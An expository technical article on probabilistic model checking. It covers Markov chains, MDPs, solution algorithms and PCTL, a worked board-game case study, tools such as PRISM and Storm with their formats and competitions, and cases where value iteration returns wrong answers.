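# Probabilistic model checking of Markov chains and Markov decision processes

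## Markov chains, decision processes and how their probabilities are computed

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random to calculate how likely an event is, or how much time or other resource a task takes on average. The randomness can come from outside, as when a wireless link loses messages or a component wears out. It can also be deliberate, as in the many network protocols that make devices wait for a random time before they transmit again, so that their transmissions do not keep colliding. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give two typical questions: what is the probability that an airbag fails to deploy on demand, and what is the expected time a protocol takes to deliver a packet?

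A model checker is a program that answers such questions by calculating over all the states of the model. The calculation covers every run the model allows, including the very rare ones, whereas a simulation samples some runs and counts their outcomes. The result applies to the real system only as far as the model's states and probabilities match that system.

Markov decision processes were studied decades before they were used in verification. *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, by Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, traces them to Richard Bellman, who in 1957 considered a machine that sometimes produces defective items and sometimes breaks down, and asked when its owner should inspect it, repair it or order parts. Verification researchers took up these models in the 1980s. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), the main motive was to prove randomised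 algorithms correct, which had turned out to be hard, especially when several processes run at once. Moshe Vardi's 1985 paper on verifying concurrent probabilistic systems was part of this early work, and Baier and colleagues call the work of Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis in the early 1990s seminal. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson devised PCTL, a language for stating requirements on Markov chains. *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (Bianco and de Alfaro, 1995) extended PCTL to systems that also contain choices, with algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

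### Markov chains, and a die made of coin tosses

A Markov chain has a set of states, an initial state, and a fixed probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′ in one step. The probabilities out of any state sum to 1. Labels such as "goal" or "fail" mark the states that a question may refer to. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state, so the state must include any relevant history. This is one reason models of real systems grow large.

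The probability that a run begins with a particular finite sequence of states is the product of the transition probabilities along that sequence. These products also determine the probabilities of more complicated events. A run reaches a target set exactly when it begins with a finite sequence that enters the target, so the reachability probability is the sum of the products for all sequences that end when they first enter the target, of which there may be infinitely many.

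The lecture slides of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, include a Markov chain that Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao invented to simulate a fair six-sided die with a fair coin. It has 13 states: seven where the coin is tossed, numbered 0 to 6, and six final states, one for each face of the die. Each toss moves the chain to one of two states, each with probability ½. State 0 leads to state 1 or 2, and state 1 leads to state 3 or 4. State 3 leads to face 1 or back to state 1, and state 4 leads to face 2 or 3. The other half is symmetric. State 2 leads to state 5 or 6, state 5 leads to face 4 or 5, and state 6 leads to face 6 or back to state 2.

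Is the die fair? Write x₀, x₁ and so on for the probability of ever reaching face 1 from each state. No sequence of tosses leads from states 2, 4, 5 or 6 to face 1, so those four values are 0. Each remaining value is the average of the values one toss later:

x₀ = ½x₁ + ½·0

x₁ = ½x₃ + ½·0

x₃ = ½·1 + ½x₁

Substituting the third equation into the second gives x₁ = ¼ + ¼x₁, so x₁ = 1/3 and x₀ = 1/6. Adding up the path probabilities gives the same answer. The shortest path to face 1 takes three tosses and has probability 1/8, and each detour from state 3 back through state 1 multiplies that by ¼, so the sum is 1/8 · (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 1/8 · 4/3 = 1/6. For face 2 the equations change to x₃ = ½x₁ and x₄ = ½, which again give x₁ = ¼ + ¼x₁ and so x₀ = 1/6. The same calculation gives 1/6 for face 3, and the other three faces have the same probability by symmetry.

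No fixed number of tosses is certain to be enough, but three equations determine the probability. Similarly, in any finite chain, once the states that cannot reach the target are given the value 0, one linear equation per remaining state determines the reachability probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a book chapter by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, notes that for large chains, tools often use iterative approximation instead of direct elimination because it scales better.

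### Adding choices

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a Markov chain with choices. Each state offers one or more actions. At each step, one of them is chosen, and the next state then follows at random from the probabilities attached to that action. According to Forejt and colleagues, the choices can represent the unknown behaviour of an environment, the order in which concurrent components take their steps, or details that the modeller has left open. For these, one usually wants to know the worst case. Choices can also represent a controller's decisions, and then one wants to know the best case and the decisions that achieve it.

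A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule for choosing actions in an MDP. In general, it maps the entire history of the run so far to a probability distribution over the currently available actions. A memoryless policy considers only the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises. Events in an MDP have probabilities only once a policy is fixed, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain called the induced chain. The states of this chain are in general the finite histories of the MDP, of which there are infinitely many. For a memoryless policy, the chain can be reduced to the states of the MDP, and for a finite-memory policy, to pairs of an MDP state and a memory content.

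The maximum reachability probability of an MDP is the highest probability of ever reaching a target that any policy achieves, and the minimum is the lowest. There are infinitely many policies, but a search only needs to consider the deterministic memoryless ones, because at least one of them always attains the maximum and at least one attains the minimum. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies.

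A small MDP illustrates most of what follows. From its starting state, action a reaches the goal with probability 0.6, fails with probability 0.1 and stays in the starting state with probability 0.3. Action b reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2. Goal and failure are final. Under the policy "always b", the probability of success is 0.8. Under "always a", the probability of success x satisfies x = 0.6 + 0.3x, so x = 6/7, or about 0.857. Action a is less likely to succeed immediately, but it is the better choice because it has a 0.3 chance of allowing another try. The maximum probability of reaching the goal is therefore 6/7 and the minimum is 0.8.

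### The Bellman equations and the states that need no arithmetic

With two actions in each of n states there are 2ⁿ deterministic memoryless policies, so trying them one by one soon becomes impossible. The Bellman equations avoid the list. For maximum probabilities they set xₛ = 1 in the target states, xₛ = 0 in states from which no policy can reach the target, and in every other state

xₛ = maxₐ Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · xₛ′

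where δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all successors s′. In words: the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the average value of the states it may lead to. For minimum probabilities, "min" replaces "max", and the states with value 0 are those where at least one policy avoids the target altogether. In the small example the equation for the maximum is x = max(0.6 + 0.3x, 0.8), with the single solution 6/7.

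Such an equation can have more than one solution. If the example gains a further action, "wait", which stays in the starting state with probability 1, the equation becomes x = max(x, 0.6 + 0.3x, 0.8), and every number from 6/7 to 1 solves it. Waiting forever never reaches the target, so the maximum probability is still 6/7. In general, as Forejt and colleagues state, the maximum probabilities are the least solution of their equations. The equations for minimum probabilities have a unique solution once the states whose minimum probability is 0 are set to 0.

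The starting state together with "wait" is the simplest kind of end component. An end component is a set of states and chosen actions in which no action can lead outside the set and the actions connect every state to every other. Some policy can therefore keep the run inside the set forever, visiting each state again and again. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it.

Before doing any arithmetic, a model checker can find the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1. It does this with four searches that use only the model's graph, which shows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

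- Maximum probability 0: start from the target and keep adding every state that has some action with a chance of entering the set collected so far. The states left over cannot reach the target under any policy.
- Minimum probability 0: do the same, but add a state only if every one of its actions has such a chance. From each state left over, some policy avoids the target forever.
- Minimum probability 1: take the states whose minimum is not 0, and keep deleting any state with an action that might lead out of the set. What survives reaches the target with certainty, whatever the policy.
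- Maximum probability 1: begin with all states as candidates. Working backwards from the target, collect the states with an action that surely stays among the candidates and has some chance of entering the collected set. The collected states become the new candidates, and the search repeats until nothing changes.

Forejt and colleagues illustrate the searches on a system that must carry out a task. After an initial step, the system can use a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts the system, or a risky one, which succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. After a failure, the system can either reset or stop for good. The maximum probability of success is 1, because the system can repeat the safe procedure until it succeeds. The search doesn't use the value 0.3, so it would give the same result if the value were 0.001. These searches save time and also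 avoid rounding errors, because they involve no numerical computation.

### Three ways to solve the equations

Value iteration starts with an estimate of 1 for the target states and 0 for all others. In each round it computes a new estimate for every state by inserting the old estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. It runs as follows on the example with actions a and b.

| Round | Value of a | Value of b | New estimate |
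|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.852 | 0.8 | 0.852 |
| 4 | 0.8556 | 0.8 | 0.8556 |

The first round wrongly ranks b above a, because the estimate after n rounds is the maximum probability of reaching the goal within n steps, and b is the better action when only one step remains. From the second round on, a ranks higher, and each further round multiplies the remaining distance to 6/7 by 0.3. Tools usually stop once the estimates hardly change between rounds, but this alone does not guarantee that the estimates are close to the true values.

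A common variant, Gauss-Seidel value iteration, uses each new estimate immediately instead of saving it for the next round. It was faster on all eight benchmark problems that Forejt and colleagues timed. On one of them, a model of a randomised agreement protocol with 166,016 states, it cut the number of rounds from 70,681 to 35,403 and the time from 369 seconds to 190.

Policy iteration computes a sequence of policies instead of a sequence of estimates. It starts with any deterministic memoryless policy, computes the exact probabilities in the induced chain, and then changes the action in each state where another action gives a higher value under those probabilities. If it starts from "always b", the value is 0.8. With that value, action a gives 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.84, so the algorithm switches to a. The induced chain now gives 6/7, b still gives 0.8, and the algorithm stops. If it changes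 an action only for a strict improvement, policy iteration always terminates, because there are finitely many such policies and none repeats. The improvement must be strict because, at the value 6/7, the "wait" action also appears to give 6/7, and switching to it would produce a policy that waits forever and never reaches the goal. Extracting an optimal policy from the final values of value iteration carries the same risk.

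Policy iteration takes a less direct path on the task system. Forejt and colleagues add a waiting action to the initial state and start from a policy that waits there, would use the safe procedure, and stops after a failure. The first revision leaves the waiting state and switches to the risky procedure, because a restart has no value under the starting policy and the risky procedure succeeds with probability 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the safe one. Success from the initial state now has probability 0.5, which gives a restart some value, so the second revision returns to the safe procedure and resets after a failure. This third policy, out of eight possible, succeeds with probability 1 from every state.

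The linear program treats the Bellman equations as a set of inequalities. For maximum probabilities, each action gives one constraint, which is that the value of a state must be at least the value of that action. The solution minimises the sum of all values under these constraints. In the small example, this means minimising x subject to x ≥ 0.6 + 0.3x and x ≥ 0.8. The first constraint simplifies to x ≥ 6/7, so the answer is 6/7. For minimum probabilities, the inequalities are reversed and the sum is maximised. In the example, maximising x subject to x ≤ 0.6 + 0.3x and x ≤ 0.8 gives 0.8. Linear programming can give exact answers, but Forejt and colleagues left it out of their timings because it did not scale to models of the size they tested.

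### Worst-case costs, and why discounting matters

In theory the ranking is the reverse. The linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, while value iteration and policy iteration both take exponential time in the worst case (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*).

Value iteration can be very slow even on a small model. Suppose a model has a row of 30 states, and a fair coin decides at each one whether to move to the next state or return to the first. Getting through the row takes 2³¹ − 2 tosses on average, more than two billion. If the far end leads to a goal or a failure with equal probability, the graph searches cannot settle the answer. Value iteration then needs billions of rounds to come near the true value of ½, because each round extends the runs it covers by only one step. Solving 30 linear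 equations gives ½ directly. Policy iteration also has exponential cases, but they seem to be rare in practice. On the eight benchmark problems, which had up to 1.9 million states, it went through between 1 and 52 policies, but it was no faster than Gauss-Seidel value iteration on any of them.

Much of this difficulty comes from the absence of discounting. Operations research and reinforcement learning usually multiply a reward that lies n steps ahead by λⁿ, for some λ below 1, so distant rewards count for little. This makes the Bellman update a contraction, meaning that if two sets of estimates differ by at most d, they differ by at most λd after one update. There is therefore only one solution, and each round multiplies the maximum error by at most λ. With λ = 0.9, a hundred rounds shrink the error by a factor of more than 37,000 in any MDP. For a fixed λ, value iteration therefore runs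 in polynomial time, and Hartmanns and colleagues cite similar results for policy iteration.

Verification cannot use discounting without changing the probability being computed, because the probability of ever crashing must count a crash at step 10,000 as fully as one at step 10. Without discounting, λ is 1, and an update is guaranteed only not to move two sets of estimates further apart. In the example with the "wait" action, the update leaves the estimates 0.9 and 1 unchanged, although both are wrong.

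### Rewards

A reward structure attaches a non-negative number to states, to actions or to both. It can stand for time, energy, lost packets or money, and despite the name it often measures a cost. The expected reward until a target is the average total that a run collects before it first enters the target. The equations resemble those for probabilities, with the reward of the current step added: for the minimum,

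xₛ = r(s) + minₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · xₛ′ ]

and xₛ = 0 in the target. For the coin-toss die, counting 1 per toss, symmetry gives states 1 and 2 the same value t. State 4 needs exactly one more toss, and state 3 needs 1 + ½t, so t = 1 + ½(1 + ½t) + ½ · 1, which gives t = 8/3. A throw of the simulated die therefore takes 11/3 tosses on average.

By convention, a run that never reaches the target has infinite reward. In the example with actions a and b, the expected number of steps until the goal is therefore infinite under every policy, because each may end in failure. The expected number of steps until either goal or failure is 10/7 for a and 1 for b. Zero-reward loops cause another problem, since a minimising policy could stay in one forever and never reach the target. Model checkers handle this by transforming the MDP to remove end components that have only zero rewards.

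The strategy most likely to succeed may not have the lowest expected cost. In a second version of the task system, Forejt and colleagues remove the reset and let the safe procedure fail with probability 0.1 and restart with probability 0.6. Always choosing the safe procedure then succeeds with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the risky one. With the step costs they assign, however, the expected cost until success or failure is 12.5 for the safe procedure and 8 for the risky one.

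### PCTL: writing down the requirement

Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, gives such questions a precise form. It has formulas φ that are true or false in a state and formulas ψ that are true or false of a path:

φ ::= true | c | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈p[ψ]

ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ

Here c is a label, ⋈ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, p is a probability and k is a number of steps. X φ means that φ holds in the next state. φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") means that φ₂ holds at some point and φ₁ holds at every state before it. Adding the bound ≤k requires φ₂ to hold within k steps. Most properties used in practice can be written with two abbreviations. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") means that ¬φ never occurs. For example, the requirement that two sensors fail together with probability below 0.05 is written P<0.05[F (fail₁ ∧ fail₂)].

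The operator P⋈p[ψ] is true in a state of an MDP if the probability of ψ meets the bound under every policy. In the two-action example, the probability of success lies between 0.8 and 0.857, depending on the policy. Both P≥0.85[F goal] and P<0.85[F goal] are false in the starting state, because the probability is below 0.85 under "always b" and above 0.85 under "always a". The formula ¬P≤0.85[F goal] means that some policy achieves a probability above 0.85, and it is true in the starting state.

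Users often want the probability itself, so tools also accept Pmin=?[ψ] and Pmax=?[ψ] as the outermost operator. A matching operator, R, handles expected rewards. Kwiatkowska and colleagues apply it to the reward at step k (I=k), the total over the first k steps (C≤k), and the total until φ first holds (F φ). In their example of a robot on a small grid, each move has a reward of 1, and a query of the form Rmin=?[F goal₂] gives the smallest expected number of moves to a goal, 19/15.

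Checking a formula proceeds from the inside out. The model checker splits the formula into its parts and computes, for each part, the set of states where it is true, starting with the labels. Negation takes the complement of a set and conjunction the intersection of two. For P with a lower bound the checker computes the minimum probability of ψ in every state, for an upper bound the maximum, and keeps the states that meet the bound. What it has to compute depends on ψ:

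- For X φ, the probability under each action is the sum over the successors where φ holds.
- For φ₁ U≤k φ₂, k rounds of value iteration give the exact answer.
- For φ₁ U φ₂, the checker first turns every state where neither φ₁ nor φ₂ holds into a dead end, and then solves an ordinary reachability problem with the states of φ₂ as the target.

The die also provides an example of a nested formula. Let "one" label the final state for face 1, which loops to itself, and take P≥0.25[F P≥0.5[X one]]. The inner formula holds in state 3, where the next toss gives face 1 with probability ½, and in the final state itself. The outer formula requires the probability of ever entering one of these two states to be at least ¼. The chain can reach them from state 0 only by moving to state 1 and then to state 3, which has probability ½ · ½ = ¼, so the whole formula is true in state 0.

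Step bounds also mean that a memoryless policy may not be optimal, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. In the two-action example, the best plan for reaching the goal within two steps is to take a first and then b if the run is still at the start, which succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.84. No memoryless policy, even a randomised one, gets above 0.81. In the grid example of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the best three-step policy sends the robot east from one of the squares if it has two steps left and west if it has only one.

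PCTL attaches a probability to one simple path condition at a time. Requirements on the order of several events along a run need linear temporal logic (LTL). Model checkers handle LTL by combining the model with an automaton that tracks the run's progress.

### Related models

In a continuous-time Markov chain, the system stays in each state for a random, exponentially distributed time, which suits models of hardware failures or jobs arriving in a queue. In a partially observable MDP, the policy can depend only on observations, and several states may share the same observation. Many questions are then undecidable. For example, Baier and colleagues report that it is undecidable whether some policy has an expected cost to the goal above a given threshold. In a stochastic game, different players control the choices in different states, and the usual question is what one group of players can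 guarantee whatever the others do.

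## A board game checked from start to finish, and the tools that do it

First Orchard is a children's board game in which the players work together against a raven. Apples, pears, cherries and plums grow on four trees, one for each kind of fruit, and each tree starts with four pieces. In every round a player throws a six-sided die. Four faces show a fruit, and the player picks one piece of that fruit if the tree still has any. The basket face lets the player pick a piece of any fruit. The raven face moves the raven one step along its five-step path to the orchard. The players win if they pick all the fruit before the raven arrives.

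*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the open-source model checker Storm, takes this game through every stage of probabilistic model checking. The game is an MDP because the die roll is random and the basket face gives the player a choice. It is simple enough that readers can check several of the computed numbers by hand.

### From the rules to a set of states

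For Orchard, a state consists of the number of pieces on each tree, the raven's distance, and the result of the current throw. Adding more would enlarge the model for no benefit. The state can omit the number of players, because they share one goal, and the contents of the basket, because winning depends only on what is left on the trees. Volk and colleagues split each round into a throw and then an action, which separates the random outcome from the players' choice.

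The first model is a small version of the game with two types of fruit, two pieces of each, a raven two steps away and a die with four equally likely faces. Each tree holds 0, 1 or 2 pieces, so there are nine combinations, eight of them with fruit left. With the raven one or two steps away, there are 16 unfinished positions. Each appears once before the throw and once for each of the four results, which makes 80 states. Another ten states are final, two where the players have won and eight where the raven has, bringing the total to 90. The same count for the full game gives 3,120 unfinished positions with seven states each, plus 629 final states, or 22,469 in all.

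Volk and colleagues generate the states from rules written in Python, using a library named Stormvogel. One function lists the actions available in a state, and another returns the possible next states with their probabilities. The program applies both to the initial state, then to every new state it finds, until no new ones appear. This process ends only if the number of states is finite. A variable that counted the rounds would make it infinite, because players can keep throwing the face of an empty tree and a game has no maximum length. The model therefore counts rounds with a reward of 1 per throw.

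The tutorial also has a version in the PRISM language, the text format of the PRISM model checker, which several other tools can read. The fragment below follows that version, with shorter names and only two types of fruit:

```
module player
  s : [0..1] init 0;   // 0: throw the die, 1: act on the result
  d : [0..4] init 0;   // 1: apple, 2: cherry, 3: basket, 4: raven

  [throw] s=0 & !ended -> 1/4 : (s'=1) & (d'=1)
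                        + 1/4 : (s'=1) & (d'=2)
                        + 1/4 : (s'=1) & (d'=3)
                        + 1/4 : (s'=1) & (d'=4);
  [takeApple]  s=1 & d=3 -> (s'=0) & (d'=0);
  [takeCherry] s=1 & d=3 -> (s'=0) & (d'=0);
endmodule

module trees
  apple  : [0..2] init 2;
  cherry : [0..2] init 2;

  [takeApple]  apple>0  -> (apple'=apple-1);
  [takeCherry] cherry>0 -> (cherry'=cherry-1);
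endmodule
```

Each command has an action name in brackets, a condition, and one or more updates with their probabilities. A primed variable is the variable's value in the next state. Commands with the same action name in different modules happen together, and only when both conditions hold. A player can therefore take an apple only if the basket has come up and the tree still has apples. If there are cherries too, two actions are available, and a policy has to pick one.

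### The queries and their answers

The first query is `Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"]`, the maximum probability of ever reaching a state labelled "PlayersWon". For the small game, Storm returns 0.5712. Fruit never returns to the trees and the raven never moves back, so the calculation fits in a table where each row after the first follows from the rows above it. With one piece of fruit left and the raven one step away, the players win on two of the four die faces (the matching fruit and the basket), lose on one, and stay in the same state on the other. The winning probability x therefore satisfies x = 2/4 + x/4, so x = 2/3.

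| Fruit left on the two trees | Raven one step away | Raven two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 19/24 |
| 2 and 0 | 4/9 | 20/27 |
| 2 and 1 | 13/36 | 145/216 |
| 2 and 2 | 13/48 | 329/576 |

The last entry is 0.5712, which matches Storm's result. A player's decision matters only in the fourth row, when the basket comes up with two pieces on one tree and one on the other. If the raven is two steps away, taking a piece from the fuller tree leaves a winning probability of 19/24, or 0.792. Emptying the other tree leaves only 20/27, or 0.741, because one face of the die then becomes useless. Strategy has little effect in the small game, since players who always make the worse choice still win with probability 0.556.

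The maximum winning probability for the full game is 0.6314, and the three solution algorithms that Volk and colleagues timed agree on it to within a millionth. The expected number of rounds lies between 20.88 and 22.34, depending on the policy. Storm can also compute the maximum probability of winning within a given number of rounds, such as 30. For any limit below 16, that probability is 0 because each round removes at most one of the 16 pieces.

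Another query computes the maximum probability of winning given that the raven at some point comes within one step of the orchard. This is 0.3198, about half the overall figure. The condition excludes many won games but no lost ones, because the raven moves one step at a time and so passes through that position in every lost game.

### Reading and re-checking the policy

On request, Storm returns an optimal policy along with the number. It stores the policy as a list that gives, for each state, the index of the chosen action among that state's actions. The list has thousands of entries and is hard to interpret until someone translates the state numbers back into fruit and raven steps. Volk and colleagues did this and found that if the basket comes up while all the trees are full, the policy picks one type of fruit and then switches to another.

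A policy that is best for one purpose may be poor for another, and a model checker can measure the difference. Volk and colleagues built the induced chain of the winning policy and computed the probability that the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives. It was 0.7726, compared with 0.9121 under the best policy for collecting cherries.

The second number is easy to confirm. A player who only wants cherries takes one whenever the cherry or the basket comes up, so a throw that either picks a cherry or moves the raven picks a cherry with probability 2/3 and moves the raven with probability 1/3. The probability of four cherries before five raven steps is (2/3)⁴ · (1 + 4/3 + 10/9 + 20/27 + 35/81) = 5984/6561, or 0.9121. Winning requires all the cherries, so under the winning policy about 14 percent of games (0.7726 minus 0.6314) end with every cherry picked and the raven in the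 orchard.

A list of 22,469 entries is hard to understand, so a policy is often converted into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action. For the Orchard policy, the default method gave a tree 15 layers deep. Volk and colleagues identify two causes, and fixing only one was not enough. The tests available to the tree were unsuitable, and Storm had chosen arbitrarily between equally good actions, which left a pattern that no small tree could reproduce.

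They therefore added a test for each type of fruit, to check whether its tree has the most fruit left. They also used PAYNT, a synthesis tool that can search for any policy that meets a requirement and fits in a small decision tree, so it did not have to copy Storm's arbitrary choices. Within a minute it found a small decision tree: pick the first type of fruit if it is the most plentiful, otherwise the second if that is, and so on. This is the rule that the small game suggests. The software could find it only after someone suspected that comparing the fruit trees would help.

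All these policies are for players who can see the whole board. Volk and colleagues also built a partially observable version in which the players know which types of fruit are left but not how many pieces. Its 22,469 states produce only 546 different observations. The best winning probability is still 0.6314, because the players can count what they have picked. But if another player randomly steals some fruit before the game begins, a policy that uses the number of pieces left on the trees wins with probability 0.6657, and the best policy without that information wins with probability 0.6599. Both figures are above 0.6314 because there is less fruit to pick.

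The numbers are exact to several digits, but only for a fair die. Volk and colleagues found that a slight bias in the die affects the result far more than the players' strategy does.

### Four tools

PRISM is the oldest of the four tools in the table below. Development began in Birmingham in 1998, and the first public release was in 2001. According to a 2024 talk about PRISM, it had 12 types of model and more than 400 case studies. It has a command line, but its graphical interface, with a model editor, a simulator and a plotting tool, makes it a convenient place to start.

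| Tool | Written mainly in | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Java | PRISM language, UMB |
| Storm | C++ | PRISM language, JANI, Petri nets, fault trees, UMB |
| mcsta (Modest Toolset) | C# | Modest, JANI, UMB |
| PET | Java | PRISM language |

Storm's developers prioritized speed and low memory use. They built it from exchangeable parts that users can call from Python, which helps when model checking is one step in a larger program. In the tutorial, for example, the policy from one query becomes the input to the next.

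The Modest Toolset covers a broader class of systems. According to Hartmanns and Hermanns, in *The Modest Toolset*, its tools are all based on the stochastic hybrid automaton, which combines random choices with real time and with quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. Its language, Modest, has resizable arrays and recursive data types, which make some systems much easier to describe. The toolset includes mcsta, a probabilistic model checker that can move very large models from memory to disk, and modes, a statistical model checker, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs. Statistical model checking needs little memory, but ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many runs, and it cannot directly handle models with open choices.

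PET, the Partial Exploration Tool, is designed to avoid building the whole model. It runs value iteration while exploring only part of the state space, which helps when most states have little effect on the answer.

All of these tools are still changing. PRISM 4.10 appeared in January 2026, and the PRISM download page gives 9 October 2026 as the release date of version 4.11. The new version adds discounted rewards for Markov chains and MDPs, can solve MDPs by linear programming, and can export the Markov chain induced by a computed policy. Storm 1.13.0 appeared in May 2026, with support for step-bounded queries on interval models, and version 1.14.0 was announced on 20 August (Storm, 2026).

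### Passing models between tools

Each tool has its own strengths, so users often want to run the same model in several of them. JANI is a format for exchanging models between tools. Like the PRISM language, it describes a model through components, variables and rules, but it uses JSON, a general data format that programs can read easily. Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues note in *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models* that people can read JANI but not easily write it. Most users write their models in another language and convert them to JANI.

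JANI and the PRISM language are poor at storing a model that exists only as a list of states, such as one generated by another program. In *UMB*, Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) generated random models of this kind and wrote out every transition in the PRISM language. PRISM read a 10,000-state model in seconds but could not read a 100,000-state model within an hour. By contrast, it needs only seconds for compact descriptions of models with tens of millions of states.

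Their alternative, the Unified Markov Binary format or UMB, stores the finished list. It has three layers: states, the choices in each state, and the branches of each choice. In the two-action example from the previous section, let the start be state 0, the goal 1 and failure 2, and let the last two loop to themselves. UMB stores this MDP in four arrays:

- State to choices: 0, 2, 3, 4
- Choice to branches: 0, 3, 5, 6, 7
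- Branch to target: 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2
- Branch to probability: 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 1, 1

In the first two arrays, each entry is the index where a block starts, and the next entry is one past its end. State 0 has entries 0 and 2, so its choices are 0 and 1, which are a and b. Choice 0 has branches 0, 1 and 2, which lead to states 1, 2 and 0. This lets a program find any transition without reading the rest of the file. Further arrays can hold labels, rewards, observations or each state's variable values.

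In tests on 36 standard models, loading a UMB file was much faster than building the same model from a PRISM or JANI description. Producing the file still requires building the model once, so the format saves time when the file is reused. It also lets users combine tools. In an example from the UMB paper, Storm built a model of an attack on Bitcoin with random time delays, reduced it from 11,475 states to 7,551, and saved it, all in under three seconds. The mcsta tool then answered a time-bounded query in 13 seconds, using an algorithm that Storm lacks. Storm had not answered the same query after two minutes, when the researchers stopped it.

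UMB cannot yet store parametric models, whose probabilities contain unknowns. Shared tests during its development exposed many subtle differences in how the tools read and wrote models, so a user who moves a model between tools has reason to compare a few results from both.

### Benchmarks and competitions

Which tool is fastest depends heavily on the test models. For years, researchers relied on a suite of 24 models from the PRISM developers. Hartmanns, Klauck and colleagues point out in *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* that most of those models work best with PRISM's original method, which stores the state space in compressed form. A tool that lists every state would therefore look worse on that suite than on a more varied one.

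Their replacement included all 24 and grew to 72 models, with 229 properties to check and 589 suggested parameter settings. The additions include planning problems, fault trees and Petri nets. The models cover areas including network protocols, biological processes and security mechanisms. Each comes in its original language and in JANI, with reference results and records of how different tools performed. Most of the models are of moderate size, and only 28 of the settings are listed with more than ten million states.

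The first QComp, a competition between such tools, took place in 2019. Nine tools worked on 100 problems from the new set. The answer to each problem was a single number: a probability, an expected reward or a long-run average. The organisers ran the tools on one server and compared their answers at a precision fixed in advance. They also assessed how easy each tool was to use and how many kinds of problem it could handle. A tool could do well in the comparison of answers without being able to guarantee that its answers were accurate. The 2020 edition kept the same problems and focused on the guarantees that the tools offer and how much those guarantees slow them down.

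Neither edition named a winner. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports that some tools solved many types of problem, while others were far better than the rest on a narrow range. A news item from RWTH Aachen, where several of Storm's developers work, nevertheless describes Storm as dominating both competitions. Any overall ranking would also have depended on the choice of problems, which the organisers based on the participants' wishes. Tools without JANI support ran only on models available in a language they supported.

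QComp 2023 covered harder questions than before. It had 19 tools in ten categories, including stochastic games, rare events and partially observable MDPs. Only six categories included experiments, and their size varied widely, with 229 problems for building state spaces but three for partially observable MDPs.

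## A Markov model on which standard solvers return wrong answers

All the tools that compete in QComp use some form of value iteration by default, according to Hartmanns and colleagues. The algorithm usually stops when a round changes no estimate by more than a small threshold, often 10⁻⁶. For years, tools reported the final estimate as the answer, although the threshold does not limit the error. Even a model with 41 states can produce an answer that is wrong in the first decimal place.

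### What a small change measures

Suppose that from some state a run reaches the goal with probability g, stays in the same state with probability p, and otherwise fails. The true probability of reaching the goal is x* = g/(1 − p). If the current estimate is x, the next one is g + px, and the difference between them is

(g + px) − x = (1 − p)(x* − x)

Each round therefore changes the estimate by 1 − p times its distance from the true value. For action a in the two-action example, p is 0.3, so the change is 70 percent of the distance and roughly indicates its size. If p is 0.999999 and g is 0.0000005, the true value is ½, but the first round raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.0000005. This change is below the threshold, so value iteration stops and returns 0.0000005.

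A tool could remove a loop like this one by rescaling the state's other probabilities. That does not help with a chain that Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege published in 2014, where the delay comes from many states together. Its states are numbered from −n, which is failure, to n, which is the goal. The start state, 0, leads to state 1 or state −1 with probability ½ each. From every other state between the two ends, a fair coin toss decides whether the run moves one state further out or returns to the start. The two sides mirror each other and a run reaches one of the ends with probability 1, so the probability of reaching the goal is ½.

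Value iteration carries information about the goal back towards the start by one state per round. Round 1 gives state n − 1 the estimate ½, round 2 gives state n − 2 the estimate ¼, and so on. Until the information reaches the start state, each round k changes only one estimate, by 2⁻ᵏ. If n is 20, round 20 raises the estimate for the start state from 0 to 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000095. This is the first change below 10⁻⁶, so the algorithm stops and returns that value instead of ½. On a longer chain, it stops in the same round and returns 0 because the estimate for the start state has not yet changed.

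Many tools use a relative threshold, which compares each change with the size of the new estimate. This makes the solver stop later, because an estimate that has just risen from 0 has changed by 100 percent. A relative threshold still gives no bound on the error.

Errors can also occur on much smaller models. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes an MDP with five states and a maximum probability of 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248. With 10⁻⁸, the result was 0.7497. Because the two tools agreed to four digits, comparing their results would not have revealed the error.

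### A harder family of MDPs

Hartmanns and colleagues turned the chain into an MDP by adding a second action to every state between the start and the two ends. The original action, "move", works as before. The new action, "jump", leads straight to the goal or to failure with probability ½ each. The model has 2n + 1 states.

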